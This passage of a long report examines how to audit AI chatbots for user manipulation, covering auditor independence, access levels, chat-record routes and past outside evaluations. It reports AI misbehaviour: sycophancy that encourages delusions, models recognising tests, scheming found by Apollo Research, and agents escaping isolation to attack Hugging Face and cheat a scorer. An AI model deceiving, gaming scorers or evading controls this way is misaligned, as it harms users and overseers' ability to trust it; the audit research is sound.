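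Ghanem and Al-Bander also use their scheme to calculate how well different audits would catch and report four kinds of fault that an AI system has missed. For the kinds that each audit handles worst, an outside firm using the audited system's model family would catch and report 8.9% of faults, while a company's own team would manage 51.6% if it used well-separated AI tools and tamper-proof records. These results contradict the usual assumption that an outsider is always better, but they rest on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose rather than measured. The in-house figure fell to 30.6% when they assumed that the team's tools were only as separate as different vendors' models. This lower figure is probably the fairer comparison for manipulation, because no fixed rule can reliably detect it.

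The weakest-link rule can also misrank audits. It gives the in-house team a grade of 1, lower than an audit with a 2 on every scale, even though the team catches more in the worst case (51.6% against 45.8%). Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and regulators to read them separately.

### What independence costs

Companies object that an auditor with no connection to them won't understand the product, and Meta's election project partly supports this objection. The academics who worked on it learned a great deal about Facebook that they could not have learned from outside. They might also have got their network data if someone on the team had known how to ask for it. A former Facebook engineer might have known how, but a strict rule against past employment would exclude that person.

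Refusing payment also has drawbacks. Wagner notes that the academics could afford to work unpaid because their universities gave them resources of their own, which experts in many other countries don't have. A regulator that accepts only unpaid auditors will mostly get professors from rich institutions, and it may wait a long time for their results, as the first election papers took about three years.

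The Gujarat experiment is the best answer to the objection that independent auditors lack experience. The same firms became more honest when plants could no longer choose them or set their pay. A law or a settlement can require access, so it doesn't have to depend on the company's goodwill. The company can keep its say over trade secrets and factual errors without choosing the auditor.

Former employees are the hardest to judge, because their knowledge of the company and their loyalty to it come from the same job. After a cooling-off period, and once they have sold their shares, they could advise the audit team on which records exist and how to word a request. Someone who has never worked for the company should decide what the evidence means and sign the conclusion.

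## What access to models, chat records and users an auditor needs

An independent auditor still needs access to the model, to customers' chat records or to the customers themselves, depending on what the audit has to show.

### From black-box to white-box access

With black-box access, the simplest kind, auditors send messages to a model and read its replies. A middle level, often called grey-box access, also shows them the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, auditors can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply).

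An auditor of manipulation also needs several things that this scale leaves out.

| Access | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Replies alone (black-box) | How often the model uses manipulative tactics in staged conversations |
| Word probabilities (grey-box) | How close it came to a manipulative reply that it didn't give |
| Weights and activations (white-box) | Whether its internal activity suggests that it is lying or has recognised a test |
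| System prompt, memory and safeguards | Whether the tests match the product, and whether the company asked for the behaviour |
| Earlier versions | When in training the behaviour appeared |
| Training objectives and data | Whether the company rewarded the behaviour |

Training objectives may matter most to a lawyer deciding whether a technique is "purposefully manipulative" under Article 5 of the EU AI Act. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. An outside tester with black-box access could have found the flattery quickly but could only have guessed at its cause.

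Earlier versions of a model help an auditor narrow down the cause of a behavior. If the model's rate of guilt trips rises from 4% to 11% between two saved versions, the auditor knows which stretch of training to ask about. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. It also says that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, and that a model may detect when someone is testing it.

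### What deeper access is worth

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up an auditing game in which teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. But the paper also cites a comparison in which white-box detectors of deception only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

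Goyal and colleagues studied how much access an auditor needs, and whether more data or computing power can replace it. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. The probes differed in their level of access to the model, their number of queries and their size, which stood for computing power. The researchers ran every combination 64 times and drew lines through the combinations that worked equally well. An auditor can substitute one resource for another wherever more of the first makes up for less of the second along such a line.

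In one of the three tasks tested, probes estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two classes). Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the gap between the groups is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

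In another task, which Goyal and colleagues call "manipulation detection", a probe tries to detect falsified audit evidence, not manipulation of people. A dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored probes on AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Across 1,500 small classifiers, probes given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. Full access to the internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.69. This result is relevant to a regulator who suspects a company of doctoring its answers, but it has no bearing on whether an auditor can recognise psychological manipulation.

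The lie-detection task is closer to psychological manipulation. It used four language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some system prompts told the model to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if, under such a prompt, the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Scores from the reply text alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's, so an access rule that suits one model may not suit another.

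The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Extra training transcripts often made these results worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the kind of lie they were trained on.

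Anyone who offers to detect manipulation from a model's activations should show results on tactics absent from the detector's training data. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some manipulation, because manipulation doesn't require lying.

Black-box access is probably enough to measure how often a chatbot manipulates people, since customers also see only its replies, but the auditor needs the same system prompt customers get and a generous number of queries. White-box access is worth pressing for if the auditor suspects that the model behaves better when tested or that the company has altered the evidence. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies negotiate access, data and computing power together, so a company that refuses white-box access might offer more queries instead.

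### Why outsiders can't read the chats

Researchers can study a social media feed from outside by recording what it shows them. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, warns against relying on companies to grant access voluntarily. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram.

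An auditor has four main ways to learn what private chats contain.

| Route | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Users export their own chats and give them to the auditor | Donors are not typical users |
| Company-run queries | The auditor writes a question and the company runs it on its records | The auditor has to trust the company's data and code |
| Secure room | The auditor reads records on a computer from which nobody can copy them | The company may leave records out |
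| Privacy-preserving summaries | Software describes groups of similar conversations without showing any of them | Rare cases can disappear |

### Donated chats

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some answered an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation that removed identifying details before the researchers saw the logs. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o as far as the researchers could tell.

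A team that included a psychiatrist and a psychology professor defined 28 behaviours, and an AI model labelled the messages for them. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages.

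The judge agreed moderately with human raters (kappa 0.57), about as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.61). All the raters had co-written the study. For the most serious topics, two researchers read every message the judge had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages about suicide or self-harm but only 82 of 133 about violence. Without that check, the study would have overstated the number of messages about violence by more than 60%.

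Moore and colleagues included only chat logs that showed signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group. An auditor can learn from their study what a delusional spiral looks like, but not how common such spirals are or whether the chatbots caused them. For example, romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have written more romantic messages.

Auditors can also reuse donated chats to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) turns transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 677 conversation histories. Current chatbots reply to these histories, and a model judge checks the replies for the behaviours that Moore and colleagues defined. The chatbots still showed these behaviours. Reusing transcripts gives auditors long, realistic conversations without putting anyone at risk. But another chatbot wrote the earlier replies, so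 the test measures how a model behaves once a spiral is under way, and a model that fails might never have started one itself.

### Records that the company holds

Companies can study far more conversations. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used software to look for emotional cues in more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. They also ran a 28-day randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. In both the platform data and the trial, very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. As with Moore's romantic messages, the correlation doesn't show whether the heavy use or the dependence came first.

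Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship. They recommend caution about such percentages because software can misread a euphemism for suicide or mistake role-play for a sincere statement. An outside auditor would need to see some of the conversations behind the percentage to judge how often such errors occurred.

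Privacy-preserving summaries make rare cases of manipulation difficult to find. Typically, a language model summarises each conversation without names, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. This protects users well and suits questions such as how many people ask for relationship advice. But an auditor checking whether a chatbot talks people out of taking their medication could miss the cases entirely if there are only a few, because the software hides small groups.

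A secure room supports stronger conclusions because the auditor can draw a random sample of chat records and read it. The auditor can also follow one customer over months, identified by a code instead of a name, which is essential for detecting manipulation that builds up slowly. To check that the records are complete, the auditor could hold 200 conversations through ordinary accounts beforehand and see whether all 200 appear in the records. This check also works when the company runs the queries, provided it can't recognise the accounts.

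Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of psychological harm with independent researchers through secure repositories. They also want companies to share borderline cases, in which a pattern of use looked worrying but no harm followed. An auditor who saw only confirmed cases of harm could not tell which warning signs also appear in harmless conversations.

### How many conversations a rare harm takes

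Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is seriously harmful. For a 95% chance of seeing even one, an auditor has to sample n conversations at random, where 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05. The answer is the same as for the rare psychotic episodes discussed earlier:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

On average, a sample of that size would contain only three harmful conversations. If a model judge also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, human raters would have to find those three among about 1,500 false alarms. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the auditor would need about 100 harmful conversations, which would require a sample of about a million.

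Harm this rare would still occur 1,000 times a day on a service with 10 million conversations a day. The auditor needs the company's own records to measure how often it occurs, because no donation project has collected close to a million randomly chosen conversations. Searching for particular words or very long sessions is a faster way to find cases and learn what goes wrong, but the auditor can't estimate the overall rate without also sampling the conversations that the search left out.

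### Researcher access under Article 40

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives some outside researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms and search engines, the same services that must undergo yearly audits. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requires the company to provide the data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess what a company is doing about them.

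A company has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request. Belli, who was closely involved in this process in 2024, contrasts it with the voluntary access that platforms withdrew elsewhere.

A university psychologist could qualify under Article 40. An accountancy firm working for profit could not, so it would rely on Article 37, which requires a company to give its own auditor all relevant data and access to its premises. ChatGPT came under these rules so recently that regulators have not yet shown how they would treat a request for its users' private chats. Most companion apps have too few EU users for either article to apply.

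### Reaching the users

A chat record may show that a chatbot discouraged someone from calling a sister, but not whether the person called her anyway. To find out, the auditor has to interview users, and the findings will depend on which users agree to talk.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users have suffered harm, and 15% of them reply to a study invitation, compared with 5% of everyone else. Harmed users would then make up about 6% of those who reply, three times their true share. The study could also underrepresent harmed users if they have left the service or are too ashamed to reply.

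The best remedy is for the company to send the auditor's invitation to a random sample of accounts, including closed accounts if it still has an address and the law allows contact. The auditor can then compare respondents' records to anonymous statistics on the people who didn't reply. The company shouldn't learn who accepted.

Support groups and clinics are better places to find severe cases, though not for estimating how common they are. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health.

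Minors are especially hard to reach. In one survey that Moore and colleagues cite, 52% of US teenagers said they regularly used AI for companionship, so an auditor of a general chatbot can't leave them out. But US research rules normally require a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and a teenager who hides a companion chatbot from their parents won't ask them for permission. An ethics committee can sometimes waive this requirement, for example when asking a parent would put the child at risk. Otherwise, adult testers can pose as teenagers to see what the chatbot tells them, but this won't show how real teenagers react.

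Some adults can't give valid consent at the time when their experience matters most to an audit. A person who believes a chatbot is conscious and in danger may see the auditor as an enemy. The auditor can wait until the person recovers and then ask for the old chats. Some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied came from family members. Auditors can use such logs to study cases in which the user has died, but an ethics committee should review this practice closely, because relatives may be handing over secrets the user meant to keep from them.

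For a long follow-up, the auditor has to arrange access before the study begins. Participants should agree at the start to let the auditor link their chats to their questionnaires and, if relevant, their medical records. The company should keep those chats until the study ends, even if it normally deletes them after 30 days. Otherwise, if the auditor learns in month six that a participant has become isolated, the chats from month two may no longer exist.

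### What companies object to

Companies have reasonable grounds to resist some of these requests. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that important trade secrets can also be evidence about a model's risks, which leads to arguments over redactions.

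If a company trains a model with an objective that rewards longer conversations, both its rivals and anyone investigating manipulation would want to know. The company could reasonably ask the auditor not to publish the exact formula, but it should not be able to stop the auditor from reporting what the objective rewarded.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes that companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it. An auditor could also require the report to mark each redaction and explain how it weakens the conclusion.

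Privacy is the best argument against handing over chats, since most users never expected a stranger to read them. But a company that already runs software over its chats to improve its product has accepted some intrusion, and it could let an auditor do similar work in a secure room. The auditor can ask users for permission to use the most sensitive material. The company shouldn't cite privacy as a reason for refusing all four routes.

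Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that even black-box access can help people copy a model's abilities, extract its training data or get round its safeguards. But any paying customer could try the same things, so this is a weak reason to refuse an auditor black-box access. White-box access is riskier because stolen weights would let someone run the model without the company's safeguards, so an auditor can accept having to work on a locked-down computer on the company's premises.

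### Evaluators inside the company

Some AI companies have begun to offer outsiders much deeper access by letting them work inside the company as embedded evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic promised the consultancy Accenture access comparable to an employee's (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

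Anthropic conceded that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is also paying its own evaluator, though it said pooled or government funding would be better. According to the AI Evaluator Forum letter, evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture helps clients use AI in many industries, so a regulator should ask how much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

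OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and chose the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but many researchers said the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

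*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will see selected unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and they can interview researchers. In return, Apollo accepts limits on what it can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

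These are better terms than most outsiders get. But if an employee admits to Apollo that managers ignored warnings about flattery, and OpenAI won't confirm it and no document proves it, Apollo could tell the public only that its conclusions have a gap.

OpenAI's programme is also a poor fit for an audit of manipulation. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, not on how ChatGPT behaves with customers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest match, a six-week project that will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. A good result would make those tests more credible, but it wouldn't show whether ChatGPT manipulates its users.

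The conditions in the open letter would give evaluators the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except where the company has to protect customers' sensitive data. Someone investigating whether a model might sabotage its developer can easily accept that exception, but customers' chats are the main evidence for an auditor of manipulation, so the contract has to say how the auditor will get them.

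Embedded evaluators give up some independence in exchange for access. They depend on the company for desks, passes and usually their next invitation, and may come to like the people they are assessing. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement, as the social media platforms did.

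A law could make access permanent. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). A California bill, the Assure Act, would instead place third-party auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Government evaluators wouldn't need a company's fee or goodwill, but they could face political pressure. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

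A regulator could split the work between two teams. Embedded evaluators could find out what the company rewarded the model for in training, confirm which versions of it customers used, and check that the random sample of chats in the secure room is complete. A separate outside team could then read the chats and interview the users.

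## What early outside evaluations of AI companies have shown

Outsiders already evaluate leading AI models, usually on terms the company has chosen. The research organisations METR and Apollo Research do much of this work, as do two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for parents, has worked with Stanford psychiatrists to rate chatbots. Few of these evaluations tested whether models manipulate users, but an auditor of manipulation can expect similar terms.

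| Evaluation | Who paid | Access | Who controlled the published text | Did it test manipulation of users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | Nobody paid METR | API for 10 business days | METR wrote it, Anthropic could edit it and METR signed off | No |
| METR and a Redwood Research scientist at OpenAI | No fee, but free API credits | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI could redact it | No |
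| Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | An early version of the model | Anthropic, in its own document | No, it tested scheming |
| UK and US institutes' joint tests in 2024 | Governments | Models before release | The institutes | No |
| Anthropic and OpenAI on each other | Each company | API with some safeguards relaxed | Each tester | Partly, through sycophancy |
| Common Sense Media on companion apps | Common Sense Media | Ordinary accounts | Common Sense Media | Yes, in staged conversations |

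### METR's tests before release

METR measures how well AI systems handle long technical tasks. In September 2026, METR (2026) reported on whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It had tested the model on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had kept to its own safety policy.

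The visible result was a short section in the system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. Anthropic's edits to METR's draft may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the draft.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on similar terms, and also received answers to a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. By the time its summary appeared in November, METR had finished a much deeper study and referred readers to that instead.

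For the deeper study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared far more internal information but could redact anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

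METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation. An auditor who gains deeper access may have to accept heavier redaction in return.

### Apollo Research's advice against a release

Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own goals. In 2025 it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo may have influenced the release, but Anthropic's own staff had also found serious faults in early versions, so the company might have made the same changes anyway.

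In early 2026, Apollo had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for less than two weeks before its release. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without many more experiments. A companion chatbot that detects when a tester is only pretending to say goodbye could likewise behave better than it does with customers.

Apollo Research has since argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. This objection applies less to a manipulation audit, because customers use only the finished model.

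### The government institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. Their published reports covered biology, hacking and software development, but not manipulation of users.

Later work by the institutes led OpenAI to change a product. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, could have let an outsider take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed the safeguards. Engineers could check these fixes by repeating the attacks, but they can seldom check a fix for manipulation this way.

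CAISI tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing permission, because anyone can download them. It found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. Some readers will doubt CAISI's neutrality because it is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI, but other researchers can download the same models and check its findings.

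The UK institute is probably the best equipped of these bodies to measure efficacy. Its researchers led the study of political persuasion that ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people and followed up with participants a month later. But they were studying persuasion in general, and did not assess whether any company's product manipulates its customers.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

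In the summer of 2025, Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results in August.

Anthropic's tests came closer to measuring manipulation than OpenAI's because they included sycophancy. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In the most worrying conversations, a simulated user described apparently delusional beliefs, and the model objected at first but began to encourage them after a few turns. Anthropic reported that this was especially common in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its own Claude Opus 4. OpenAI concentrated on other problems, such as whether Claude models invented facts or obeyed conflicting instructions.

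The testers were highly skilled, and Anthropic published findings that embarrassed both itself and its rival. But neither company was independent in the usual sense. Each could gain customers by making the other look bad, and each also had a reason to be lenient, since the other was testing its models at the same time. Anthropic used Claude-based agents for part of the testing, so the results may reflect Claude's standards for a good reply.

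OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its earlier models, but it had released GPT-5 before the results appeared, so it is hard to credit the exercise with the improvement. Users' complaints had forced a faster change that April, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

### Common Sense Media's ratings

Common Sense Media tests chatbots through ordinary accounts, with adults posing as teenagers. In April 2025, working with Stanford's Brainstorm mental health lab, it rated companion apps including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika an "unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. When one tester told a chatbot that friends thought the two of them talked too much, it replied that the tester shouldn't let other people decide that.

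In a November 2025 report, Common Sense Media and the Stanford lab judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots often responded well to a single explicit message about self-harm. They did worse when the tester scattered warning signs through a long conversation, as a real teenager might.

The ratings come closest of these evaluations to an audit of manipulation because they end in a public verdict that the companies can't edit. Clinicians also contributed to them. But the testers deliberately looked for problematic replies, so, as with red-teaming, the ratings don't measure how common those replies are.

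Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. By then the company also faced lawsuits from bereaved families and pressure from regulators, so Common Sense Media deserves only part of the credit. The organisation's independence needs checking, because it announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024 and the two backed a joint ballot measure on children and AI in California in January 2026.

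### The review after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who joined them as a contractor.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. The investigation had nothing to do with manipulation of users, but METR described its terms in unusual detail:

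- OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days.
- METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits.
- The researchers could answer seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added.
- They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
- They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
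- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100.

The evaluation's scope left out much of what a regulator would want to know. METR agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI published its own report the same day, acknowledging that it had missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR had not seen that report in advance and had no mandate to check it. An AI company could similarly let an auditor study how its chatbot flatters people but not who at the company ignored complaints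 about it.

At first the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last of the extra visits, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search, and the researchers substantially revised their report as a result.

They also checked whether the records were complete by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor of a chatbot could similarly take 100 user complaints and look for the conversations behind them.

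The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The model produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The researchers say they can't rule out that it lied to them. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for shared technology, this arrangement would score 0 wherever people did not recheck the work.

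METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. The researchers say this pressure affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators are this candid. Requiring companies to give outside evaluators access would reduce the pressure.

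### The EU's contracts for testing manipulation

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself without being invited, and it has hired contractors to help. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice named after the law, divides the work into six contracts, one of them for harmful manipulation. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total at €9.08 million. A procurement consultant breaks this down by contract in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

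| Lot | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80 million | 20% |
| Cyber offence | €2.00 million | 22% |
| Loss of control | €1.80 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million | 13% |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

The Commission set these budgets before choosing contractors, so the final contracts may be worth less.

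The contractors for the five risk lots do the same kinds of tasks, in varying amounts. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could arise and what level of risk should trigger concern. They adapt existing public tests and build new ones that only the Commission can see, which makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass them. They also write a standard procedure and reporting template, brief the AI Office on new developments, and run complex evaluations, including red-teaming, on request.

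FAR.AI leads the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear lot. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI says it will also red-team as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, but it doesn't name that lot's lead contractor. The lead contractor matters more than the red team because it will presumably help decide what counts as harmful manipulation and how much is too much. Another regulator that wants to rely on the results should ask the AI Office who leads the manipulation lot and which psychologists work on it.

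In other lots, testers have teamed up with subject specialists. FAR.AI's partners include SecureBio, which builds tests of biological threats and had already won a contract from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group, which leads the sociotechnical lot, is working with academics from Leiden and Oxford. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the AI Office chose the consultancy Capgemini, along with Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, for a separate consortium on hacking risks.

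The FAR.AI and Technopolis contracts run for about three years. If the manipulation contract does too, its budget would be €400,000 a year, not much more than the value of the API credits METR used in six days at OpenAI. A human experiment the size of Google DeepMind's, with 10,101 participants at $15 each, would cost about $150,000 in payments alone, roughly a third of a year's budget. The contractor can probably afford staged conversations with every major model, but not a large experiment on each.

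The lot also covers only the systemic risks of general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, and they may have even less to spend. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said that "most member states are almost broke" and are losing technical experts to better-paid jobs, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter.

The AI Office has also begun to consider who is fit to evaluate models for AI companies. In July 2026, it consulted experts from 19 organisations on a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

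### Who has the means to evaluate

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that an evaluator must be free from a developer's influence, able to run and repeat its tests, and able to keep working after a project ends. They distinguish control over a test's design, such as what counts as harm, from control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test requires.

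Adan and colleagues examined 12 AI evaluation projects concerning Africa. In three, African researchers designed tests of AI models but relied on outsiders for the resources to run them, and none of these projects was more than partially independent. Only two of the 12 were highly independent. Sunbird AI ran one in Uganda with grant money, and South African researchers ran the other with their own hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence.

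In three joint exercises by ten government AI institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, all of which involve deceiving people, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but didn't control the scorer.

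Poverty doesn't fully explain this, since Canada had no documented role in running models either. The published records don't show whether either country wanted one. One of the African medical studies needed only a single consumer-grade graphics card, but the hospitals that supplied its scans had no part in designing the evaluation. An auditor of a chatbot used in Kenya should therefore pay Kenyan specialists to label replies and also give them control over the definitions and scoring.

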